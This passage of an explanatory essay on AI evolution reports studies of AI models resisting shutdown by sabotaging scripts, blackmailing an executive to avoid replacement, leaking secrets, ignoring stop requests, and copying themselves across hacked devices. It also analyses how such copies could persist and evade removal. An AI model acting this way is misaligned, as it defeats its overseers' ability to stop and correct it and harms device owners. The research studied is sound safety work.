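which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any subject, including numbers, moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it where it is. If the student starts from different weights, its own table differs from the teacher's and the guarantee is lost.

The calculation assumes a small change in weights, but the cat-loving teacher only had a different instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes an explanation that also covers instructions, in which the student learns a fixed adjustment to its internal activity that has much the same effect as the instruction had on the teacher.

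Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on a training method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains only a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. In one experiment they trained a student model that normally said "wolf" in 8.9 per cent of answers. After training, it said "wolf" in 50.4 per cent of answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when given none.

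In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get the effect when they trained all the weights, though in a much smaller model. They also varied what teacher and student had in common. For each pairing, they trained many students and counted those that preferred the target animal more than did any of the control students, which learned from an unbiased model's numbers.

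| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size, same family | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore does not require shared starting weights, but it is far weaker without them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap with larger models, after training two students on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that favoured cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of answers, while the student from Meta's Llama family did so in a few per cent. Some traits may cross more easily between model families. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation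 Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and removed every mention of the name from its output. A student from Google's Gemma family trained on that output still came to rank GPT as its most likely identity.

Boudry and Friederich point out that borrowing between companies tangles the lines of descent. Ideas and visible habits pass easily between companies. But a developer that trains a new version on output from an older version of the same model may also pass on traits it cannot see in the data, and a rival that starts from different weights will receive much less of them. This hidden inheritance would therefore make a new model especially similar to its own predecessors, as heredity requires.

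However, the experiments cover only one step of inheritance. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that researchers still need to find out whether traits survive repeated rounds of distillation. It also states that the effect does not occur between unrelated models, which the newer results contradict. If each round passed on half of a preference, only about 3 per cent of it would remain after five rounds. Selection could still preserve such a trait, but only by favouring it strongly enough to offset the loss in every round.

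### Where human decisions thin out

People made all the important decisions about GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra, and a single company could enforce them. No one has that power over a model with open weights, because its developer can take it off a website but cannot delete the copies on other people's computers. If OpenAI had published the weights of its sycophantic update, the users who liked it could have kept running it and built new models from it. People would still have made decisions about each copy, but no one could have stopped them all. The drift in licences shows the same loss of control on a small scale, since the first developer's conditions tend to disappear from the licences of descendant models.

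Human decisions are also becoming rarer inside companies, because developers are handing more of the work of building models to models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they are added. Some of that code will help train later versions of Claude, so one version now influences the next through code as well as data.

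Anthropic also measures how often its Claude coding agent succeeds by having another Claude decide whether the agent finished the job without needing correction. In a test of research judgement, the company took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which was shown how the work had turned out, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It rated the best model's suggestion higher 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

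Anthropic notes that the comparison was not fair, because it had picked moments when the human choice left room for improvement. The results have a sampling uncertainty of about eight percentage points either way. The judge and the model being judged were also both Claude models. If a Claude judge tends to prefer answers that resemble its own, the figures will overstate Claude's performance, and a company that used such a judge to choose between candidate models would be favoring models that resemble the judge.

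Even a slight leaning could have a large effect if it persisted. Suppose that half of all candidate models share the judge's style, and that the leaning gives them 11 successors for every 9 that other models leave. After ten generations, their share would be

$$\frac{(11/9)^{10}}{(11/9)^{10} + 1} \approx 0.88$$

Nobody would have chosen the style, and it need not be useful. This illustration assumes that successors inherit the style and that human preferences do not count. The sycophancy case suggests that people's preferences can be just as misleading, so replacing a human judge with a model does not necessarily make selection worse, though it does make the judge more likely to repeat the same errors.

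In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The term comes from a six-level scale by the research organisation Epoch AI and means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at this level or the one below, where the AI does large pieces of a task under close direction.

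Anthropic measured this itself, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* says it used internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic has an interest in appearing advanced, and perhaps also in appearing candid about the risks. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own staff's, which would let them check the measurement.

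The figure also describes who carries out research tasks, not who makes the decisions, and a person can supervise a task closely or hardly at all. In one project that Anthropic describes, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, so this is still a breeder scenario.

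Harris's model assumes that people no longer control what AI programs design. Anthropic's work has not reached that point, since the company says Claude is not fully autonomous in any area it measured. At the top of the company's scale, a system would identify a problem, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

Supervision at this scale is largely automatic. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. A monitoring program checked each action before it happened, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analysed. The monitoring system also flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further review, and people see about 50 of them. These reviewers look for misbehaviour, and deciding which model to release is a separate job. Anthropic's published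 account does not describe Claude making that decision, but the people who make it increasingly depend on code, experiments and scores that Claude has produced.

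## Copying that no developer decided

A company that runs its own models decides how many copies exist, even if other models now do much of the work that goes into that decision. AI could spread without such a decision in two ways. People can carry a persona, a stable character that a model adopts, from one chat to another as text, and an agent could install working copies of itself on other computers. Personas have already spread among users, though the evidence is anecdotal. The evidence on self-copying agents comes from tests in which researchers told them to copy themselves.

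### Characters that users carry between chats

The best-known account of spreading personas is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong about people who became deeply attached to chatbot characters, many of which talked about spirals. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay on the same cases, describes these "Spiral Personas" as spreading between users and between models through "seeds" and "spores". These are pieces of text that users save or post, which can bring back a similar character in a new chat.

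Lopez collected the cases by reading what users had made public. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (nyxwrites, 2026) disputes some of that essay's claims but praises it for covering a year of such material in more depth than anyone else had. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes the same kind of search through "hundreds if not thousands" of Reddit accounts and reports finding people who posted on behalf of AI systems.

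Such a search shows that the phenomenon exists but gives little evidence of how common it is. In the spring of 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a thousand accounts would be two in every million users. The search also finds only texts that somebody posted, so nobody knows how many people tried a seed and lost interest. A reader can't tell from a post whether the model wrote the text freely, the user asked for it in detail, or the user wrote it alone.

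Personas clearly vary, but heredity is harder to establish. Two users of the same model may get similar personas because the model responds to mystical questions in a similar way, even if no text passed between them. To test whether copied text causes the resemblance, researchers could start many new chats, put a seed into half of them and an unrelated mystical text into the rest, and compare how closely the personas in each half resemble the one the seed came from. Without such a comparison, resemblance between personas is weak evidence that one descended from another.

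If personas do inherit traits through text, some traits could easily lead people to copy a persona more often. If a character says it is afraid of disappearing, a sympathetic user may save it and post its seed. Talk of survival could then become more common among personas because it moves people, whether or not any model wants to survive, though nobody has measured whether this happens.

The most harmful personas would not necessarily spread best, because a persona that depends on people to spread it can spread less if it harms them. Suppose one persona gets its user to post ten times a week, but the user quits from exhaustion after three weeks, while another gets two posts a week for a year. The first produces 30 posts and the second 104. The first persona's posts do come sooner, which is an advantage while the audience is still growing.

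In *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, the theoretical biologist alexwasburne points out that tools, from obsidian blades to telephones, have always multiplied through the people who use them. Personas spread the same way. Because users decide which texts to pass on, this is artificial selection, but the model's developer has little part in it.

### Agents made of text

A persona that can operate a computer may not need a user to spread it. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, considers agents built with OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model pursue tasks over long periods. The model usually runs on a company's computers, and a set of text files of about 50 kilobytes distinguishes one agent from another. An agent can therefore replicate by copying those files to another computer and starting the program there. In the essay's harmless example, a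 user asks her agent to do this with her own account, and a second agent is running by morning.

Text is much easier to copy than weights. By the essay's estimate, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, 20 million times the size of the agent's files. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the files would take 0.04 seconds to upload and the weights about nine days. Running the weights also requires expensive hardware, whereas an agent made of text can send its requests to a model already running elsewhere.

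Text is also easier to change, because an agent can add a sentence to its own files without any training. The agent usually still works afterward, because a language model can follow instructions that contain mistakes or additions. Thomas Ray had to design a special language for Tierra to make its programs similarly tolerant of changes. Agents can also combine parts of each other's files, so their lines of descent would be even more tangled than those of models.

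Such agents could therefore meet all of Lewontin's conditions. Their files differ, copies preserve the differences, and some files might lead agents to make more copies than others. The essay predicts that the resulting agents will be better at spreading and more inclined to do it, within the limits of the models they use. An instruction to keep running could spread this way from file to file without any change in a model's weights. The instruction's effect would depend on which model read it.

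The essay describes a risk and reports no case of an agent spreading this way. It compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and describes stolen weights as a greater danger. An agent made of text depends on hosting companies, model providers and payment services, any of which could cut it off. Cutting it off would be harder if the agent used a model with open weights on computers that no single company controlled.

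In the LessWrong discussion of *Personality Self-Replicators*, one commenter argued that most self-copying agents might be welcome. The commenter reasoned that fraud and theft are a small part of the economy compared with honest trade, so agents that have to earn money to keep running might mostly do useful work. That is reasonable for agents that pay for their computers, but an agent that takes over other people's machines can keep running without doing useful work.

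### Four thresholds

News reports about self-copying AI often treat a successful test as if it showed that AI can spread and evolve on its own. There are four separate thresholds:

| Threshold | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Able to copy | A system makes a working copy when someone tells it to | Several tests on computers that researchers had prepared |
| Copies unprompted | A system makes copies although nobody told it to | The tests below did not measure this |
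| Persists against removal | New copies appear at least as fast as people remove old ones | Ordinary malware has done this for long periods |
| Evolves | The copies meet Lewontin's conditions | Clear in small digital organisms, possible for personas |

A system can cross a later threshold without crossing an earlier one. Personas, for example, may evolve even though they cannot copy themselves, because users copy them. Ordinary computer worms, by contrast, persist but mostly do not evolve.

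Whether a model copies itself unprompted matters most for judging whether it has a survival drive. It matters less for safety, because a criminal can give the instruction. Once a model can copy itself on command, one person can start a feral population by giving the command and then losing control of the copies.

### Tests in which models followed instructions

Around the end of 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China claimed that AI had crossed a "red line" by replicating itself. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that they gave two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, software for operating a computer and told them to copy themselves. In ten trials, Llama succeeded 50 per cent of the time and Qwen 90 per cent. In one scenario, the researchers had set the model up to copy itself when it detected that a shutdown was coming.

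*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* criticises the study for statistical gaps and notes that a copy only had to run on a separate file system. Five successes in ten trials are consistent with a true rate from 19 to 81 per cent, and nine in ten with a rate from about 55 to nearly 100. The study shows that models could copy files and start a program when told to, which is a small part of what spreading would take.

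RepliBench (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers more of the necessary skills. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, including getting money and computing power, copying weights, and staying in operation. In 15 of the 20 families, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That is a generous standard, since a model that fails 93 per cent of the time has about an even chance of meeting it. Models were weakest at setting themselves up robustly on new computers and remaining there.

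AISI also cautioned that a model's success at individual steps does not prove that it can complete the whole replication process. If replication takes five independent steps and a model succeeds at each 90 per cent of the time, it completes all five 59 per cent of the time. With a 50 per cent success rate at each step, that falls to 3 per cent.

In May 2026, the American organisation Palisade Research reported a test of the full sequence between separate computers. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, these were the success rates:

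| Model in control | Weights installed | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6–19% |

Successful copies could make further copies. Live in the Future reports that each successful copy took about 50 minutes, and that Claude and GPT installed Qwen because neither had access to its own weights. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports that the researchers had planted flaws in the target computers. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* adds that the researchers had told the models to replicate and given them the tools.

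Claude's 81 per cent is the highest figure in the table but the least relevant to evolution, because it is not heritable. Claude leaves behind a Qwen model, which will do only as well as Qwen does. A population grows only if each copy makes more than one successful copy before somebody removes it. A model that succeeds in 33 per cent of attempts therefore needs a little over three attempts, and one that succeeds in 6 per cent needs about 17.

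### Anthropic's experiments with household devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic examined whether small models could spread over cheap devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. Anthropic published the study on 12 October. According to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian news report, Zhou and Freeman left out the step of breaking into a device, because earlier research had covered it, and concentrated on whether a model could get an AI system running on unfamiliar hardware.

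Small models managed many of the individual steps. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters, set up another small model on eight of nine types of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the researchers also ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or about 34,000 a day, which is enough for an agent to do some work very slowly. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), the researchers themselves had set up that model on the boxes.

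No small model completed the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, did so in a simplified test on a network of eight simulated devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices could not hold it, and it installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on them.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports the objection that the tests did not show self-replication, because they were simplified and the controlling model stayed elsewhere. The critics are right if the individual is a set of weights, since GLM-5.2 left no copies of itself, but not if it is the agent's program and instructions, which did pass from device to device. The agents still depended on GLM-5.2 to direct them, so switching off its server would have stopped the spread.

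In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a university prototype that avoided this dependence by running its AI models on machines it had already infected.

Zhou and Freeman projected that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators may be possible soon after. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a timeframe of 6 to 12 months for a swarm of them, according to *Anthropic предупреждает*. The projection is plausible because it only requires an existing trend to continue for a few months, but it covers only scores on a simplified test. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that the test omitted some security steps. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* notes that Anthropic has not publicly demonstrated a replicator spreading between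 real consumer devices in ordinary use.

### Where variation could come from

A program that copied its own weights to a million devices would not evolve, because the copies would be identical, like a million instances of a model run by a company. Rare copying errors would hardly alter this, since a random change to one of several billion weights would probably have no noticeable effect.

The notes that agents write for one another are a more promising source of variation. In another of Zhou and Freeman's experiments, when a Qwen3.5-9B agent got stuck, a new instance replaced it and inherited its record of errors and attempted solutions. 华尔街见闻 reports that the first generation set up a working model in 45 per cent of attempts, and later generations in 61 to 84 per cent, although the weights never changed. Letting the small model consult the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did not help, because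 the small model could not formulate useful questions.

Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* compares this to Lamarckian evolution. The comparison is apt, and it means the improvement came from what agents learned, not from selection. To demonstrate selection, researchers would have to let agents with different notes compete for the same devices and find that those with better notes left more copies.

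Fine-tuning could change the weights, but it needs much more memory than running a model. A common method of training all the weights needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, compared with 2 for running a model at ordinary precision. For nine billion parameters, that is 144 gigabytes instead of 18. Fifteen television boxes with 4 gigabytes each have 60 gigabytes in total. Methods that train only a small addition to the weights need far less, so fine-tuning on captured devices may be possible, but it would compete for resources with the agent's other tasks.

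An agent could also replace its model with a better published one, as GLM-5.2 installed Llama. Its instructions and notes would then pass from one device to the next while the weights changed. The lineage would consist of text, and developers with no connection to the agent would supply its improvements in ability.

### How many generations there is room for

Doubling quickly uses up the available machines. A population that starts with one copy and has room for *M* copies can double

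$$g = \log_2 M$$

times before it is full. Kimwolf, a network of devices infected with ordinary malware, included about two million machines. If 15 of them are needed to run one copy of a model, there is room for about 133,000 copies, which takes only 17 doublings.

Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. Centrum.cz reports that setting up the AI software alone took 28 to 51 hours for a smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one. The table therefore uses doubling times of two and six days:

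| Room for copies | Doublings until full | At two days each | At six days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 6 days | 18 days |
| 133,000 | 17 | 34 days | 102 days |
| 2 million | 21 | 42 days | 126 days |
| 1 billion | 30 | 60 days | 180 days |

Even with room for a billion copies, a population that starts from one copy can double only about 30 times. Because old copies remain, the average copy is separated from the first by only half as many acts of copying as there were doublings, or about eight or nine in a population of 133,000. Each act of copying gives something heritable a chance to change, so a typical line of descent has very few such chances.

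Selection also has little time to act. Suppose one copy in 1,000 has a trait that multiplies its numbers by 2.4 in the time other copies take to double. After 17 doublings, copies with the trait make up only about 2 per cent of the population. A trait would need to be far more advantageous than this to take over while the population was still growing.

Once the machines are full, a new copy can only take the place of an old one. If owners clean or replace 5 per cent of infected devices each day, a copy lasts 20 days on average, and the population goes through about 18 generations a year. At that rate, the 1,500 generations that Tierra went through overnight would take over 80 years.

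Better hardware would make copying faster. At the 50 minutes per copy in Palisade's test, 17 doublings would take about 14 hours. But there are fewer powerful computers than television boxes, and their owners have more reason to notice when someone else is using them. A persona's text takes seconds to copy, and its spread is limited by the number of interested people rather than the number of machines.

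These limits apply to selection among copies, not to what agents learn and pass on. Qwen's notes improved its results within a few generations, although the researchers had set the task.

### Removing copies that spread

Whether copies persist depends on how fast people remove them. *Anthropic предупреждает* cites the cleaning up of Mirai, another network of infected devices, as evidence that internet providers can help by isolating affected customers. The effort removed 92 per cent of infections in 14 days. If removal proceeds at a constant rate *k*, then

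$$e^{-14k} = 0.08$$

and *k* is about 0.18 per day, which halves the number of infections every 3.8 days. Copies that double every two days would still increase under this pressure, though their numbers would take a little over four days to double. Copies that double every six days would decline by half about every 11 days.

Some of the doubling times that researchers expect for small replicators are therefore short enough for the population to grow, while others are so long that it would shrink. The Mirai figure is probably optimistic as a general rate, because many providers would act more slowly and cleaned devices could be infected again. AI agents might also adapt to the defences. However, manufacturers can slow every kind of replicator by reducing the number of vulnerable devices before anything starts to spread.

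Removal may not be permanent if people want the copies back. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example of Emotet, a malicious program. Police in eight countries acted against it in 2021, seizing servers and making arrests, but it was spreading again within a year. A program that cannot adapt can survive this way as long as somebody is willing to restart it.

Removal would also favour heritable traits that help agents escape notice, much as pesticides favour resistant insects. The remaining agents would be those that barely slowed a device down, sent little data and committed no obvious crimes. An agent that resisted deletion could do worse than one that stayed unnoticed, because resisting would alert the device's owner.

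## Survival-like behaviour in models that never reproduced themselves

No large language model in use today descends from models that survived by copying themselves. Developers trained each one, kept some versions and retired others. According to the no-evolution argument, models with this history should lack survival drives, but that follows only if nothing other than natural selection can produce such drives. Since 2025, researchers have tested the conclusion by telling models that they are about to be shut down or replaced.

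### A shutdown notice during a maths test

Palisade Research ran the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025). The researchers gave each model easy maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that its computer was going to shut down. It could allow the shutdown and leave problems unsolved, or disable the shutdown script and carry on. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of the first 100 runs.

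The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown. Three OpenAI models still disabled the script in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given this instruction, and Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted even without it. None of these models has an evolutionary history, so that can't explain why some resisted and others didn't. The difference more likely comes from how the companies trained them.

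Critics said the instructions conflicted, because a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish its problems. Palisade therefore tried clearer wording, but OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47 per cent of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

A later version of the study covered thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs without an instruction to comply. Adding that instruction to the user's message reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3, 0 for GPT-5 and 72 for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2 per cent.

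Schlatter and colleagues also found more sabotage when they moved the instruction not to interfere with shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. This happened even though OpenAI trains its models to give developers priority over users. Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials, and *Existential Indifference* (2026) gives the highest sabotage rate as 97 per cent, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. A rate of "shutdown resistance" is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

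### Whether the instructions were unclear

Researchers at Google DeepMind rebuilt the test and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning to find out why it resisted. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) reports how often the model complied under different conditions, with 1,000 runs of each:

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
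| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

DeepMind counted the model as complying only if it immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. Saving its work first counted as a failure, so not all of the 93 per cent of failures in the first row were sabotage. In some other failures, the model seemed to treat doing nothing as the way to accept shutdown, so the researchers also explained how to comply.

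The clarified instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs, both with and without the threat of a wipe. DeepMind concluded that the models had been trying to complete what they took to be their main task. A thousand runs without a failure make a failure rate above about 0.3 per cent unlikely, though they can't prove that the rate is zero.

Palisade's executive director, Jeffrey Ladish, answered in *All Compute Is Food*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He agreed that the models probably did not fear death, but objected that DeepMind had compared only a survival drive with confusion, whereas Palisade had mainly suspected a drive to complete tasks. Palisade had also tried DeepMind's exact prompts on its own set of models, and some still resisted part of the time.

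DeepMind tried the reverse and found Palisade's clarified prompts less effective than its own. The two groups agree that wording has a large effect and that the experiment is not strong evidence of a survival drive, but they disagree about how much of the behaviour ambiguity explains. An instruction to allow shutdown even with the task unfinished is hardly ambiguous, so codex-mini's 47 per cent under that instruction needs further explanation. But the last row of the table is hard to reconcile with a survival drive, because a model that valued staying on for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist shutdown after submitting its answers.

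### Replacement at a fictional company

Geoffrey Hinton's remark that chatbots want to survive drew on a test from a different line of research. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in the role of an agent that monitors a company's email. In one scenario, the model learns from the emails that an executive will replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. It can send emails without approval, so it can threaten to expose him.

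The researchers varied two things separately. They could threaten the model with replacement, and they could give it a goal, such as serving American interests, that the company was about to abandon. With both present, most models resorted to blackmail most of the time. They then removed the conflict: the model had no assigned goal, and the emails described the replacement as a better performer with the same priorities. The effect differed greatly between models:

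| Model | Blackmail with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail with threat only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a goal conflict. In a related scenario, the model faced a goal conflict but no threat, and it could leak military blueprints to a company that shared its goal. Every model leaked them at least occasionally, and GPT-4.1 did so in 99 per cent of runs. The researchers had made clear that leaking would not increase the model's influence at its own company, so self-preservation could not have been the motive.

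These percentages do not estimate how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Anthropic repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave, and removed honest alternatives, for example by making the rest of the board unreachable. Comparisons between conditions are more informative, and they show that some models resisted replacement even when nobody had given them a goal to protect.

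### Interrupting ordinary work in 2026

Newer tests resemble normal use more closely. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took records of AI agents at work, cut each one short, inserted a request to stop and asked a model to respond. The records came from two collections of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a set of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that showed whether the request came from its authorised operator. They ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 150 tasks, six kinds of request and ten positions in each record.

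Models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. In an earlier round without the signature check, failures were usually much more common. The researchers also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents read during their work, where stopping would be the mistake. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
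|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some apparent resistance is caution about who is giving the order. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of unsigned requests to stop, but on Terminal-Bench it obeyed every request when it could check the sender. Gemini usually stopped no matter who asked, so an attacker could halt its work by planting a sentence in a spreadsheet.

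Caution doesn't explain every failure, because in 60.8 per cent of those on SWE-chat the model had already confirmed that the request was genuine. These cases made up a little under 1 per cent of all SWE-chat tests. Some models' responses gave unfinished work as the reason. In the round without signatures, 77 per cent of failures were silent, meaning the model just continued its task.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (2026), Palisade Research also repeated its test with a robot dog controlled by a language model. The model's task was to patrol a room with a large red shutdown button. When it saw a person press the button, it sometimes altered the code that would have switched the robot off. It prevented shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to say that the real robot behaved differently from the simulated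 one.

### Four explanations without an evolutionary history

A model can resist shutdown even if its ancestors never copied themselves. At least four other causes could produce this resistance, and their predictions differ from those of a survival drive.

| Explanation | When resistance should be strong | When it should disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Survival drive | When the loss is permanent | Only if something the model values more outweighs it |
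| Instrumental self-preservation | When shutdown would defeat a goal | When the goal is complete, or a successor will pursue it equally well |
| Training that rewards finishing tasks | During an unfinished task that resembles training | When stopping counts as success |
| Imitation of human text | When a person in the same position would fight for life | When the model has learned to speak as a character who accepts shutdown |
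| Role-play prompted by the test | When the set-up reads like a story or a puzzle | When nothing in the situation suggests a part to play |

More than one cause can operate in the same run. A model might learn from human writing that characters resist death, and from training that finishing tasks is rewarded.

#### Instrumental self-preservation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the classic case for this explanation in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves unless designers took explicit steps to prevent it, because a system that is switched off usually cannot achieve its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called such aims convergent, meaning that they help with many different final goals in many situations.

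Suppose an agent expects an outcome worth *U* to its goal if it keeps running and one worth *P* if someone shuts it down. Left alone, the shutdown has a probability *g*. By interfering, the agent can reduce this to *f*. Interference then gains it

$$(g - f)(U - P)$$

An agent that has solved five of ten problems and cares only about the number it solves has *U* = 10 and *P* = 5. If interference cuts the risk of shutdown from 100 to 20 per cent, the agent can expect to solve four more problems. Once it has submitted all its answers, *U* and *P* are equal and it gains nothing from interfering. If shutdown would help the goal, *P* is larger than *U*, and the agent has a reason to press the shutdown button itself. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that proves this last symmetry under more general conditions. The formula does not refer to reproduction, and whether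 the agent prefers to stay on depends on the task.

The results mostly fit this explanation. All three models in DeepMind's test accepted shutdown after they had finished. GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in 80 per cent of runs when its successor would have pursued an opposing goal, and never when the successor had the same priorities. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, the message that someone had cancelled the task produced the least resistance in all three sets of records. That message removes the reason to continue, but it also doesn't explicitly threaten the model with termination.

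Claude Opus 4 fits less well, because it still blackmailed in 86 per cent of runs when a successor would have continued its work. Anthropic found that models in such runs sometimes doubted that the new system really had the same priorities, which would make self-preservation instrumentally sensible. In other runs they simply asserted that self-preservation was critical, or made up a rule that permitted it.

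Thorstad objects that the theoretical argument shows only that staying on helps an agent with one goal. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, so complying with an order to shut down can serve its goals overall better than finishing the task. He is right that the argument doesn't establish how strongly an agent will resist. Whether a model resists then depends on how much weight its training gives to instructions, which would explain why a firmly worded sentence changed Grok 4's rate of resistance from 72 to 2 per cent.

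#### Training that rewards finishing tasks

Developers now train models by having them attempt large numbers of programming and maths problems and reinforcing whatever leads to a correct answer. This could give a model a habit of getting round obstacles, even if it never calculates that shutdown would defeat its goal. Ladish thinks this is the main cause of o3's behaviour. He contrasts it with the fear of death in animals, which he attributes to reinforcement over evolutionary time.

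A commenter on Palisade's post tested the idea by rewriting the instructions as a scoring rule. The model earned points for solving problems, but once it received a shutdown notice, it earned points only if the shutdown took place. Shutdown avoidance fell to 0 in 100 runs for both o3 and o4-mini, and to 1 in 100 for codex-mini. With an added warning that the model would never run again, the figures were 2 for o4-mini and 0 for the other two. The commenter had adjusted the prompt while testing o4-mini and codex-mini, so o3 is the fairest check. A survival drive could still exist and be outweighed by the drive to earn points, but it would have to be weak.

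The silent failures in the 2026 tests also suggest habit more than calculation. On SWE-bench, models gave no justification in 52 per cent of the cases in which they failed to stop. The failure rate there rose from 0.3 per cent early in a task to 1.2 per cent later, and models more often explained that the work was nearly finished. But on Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to stop most often near the beginning, largely because it treated the requests as suspicious.

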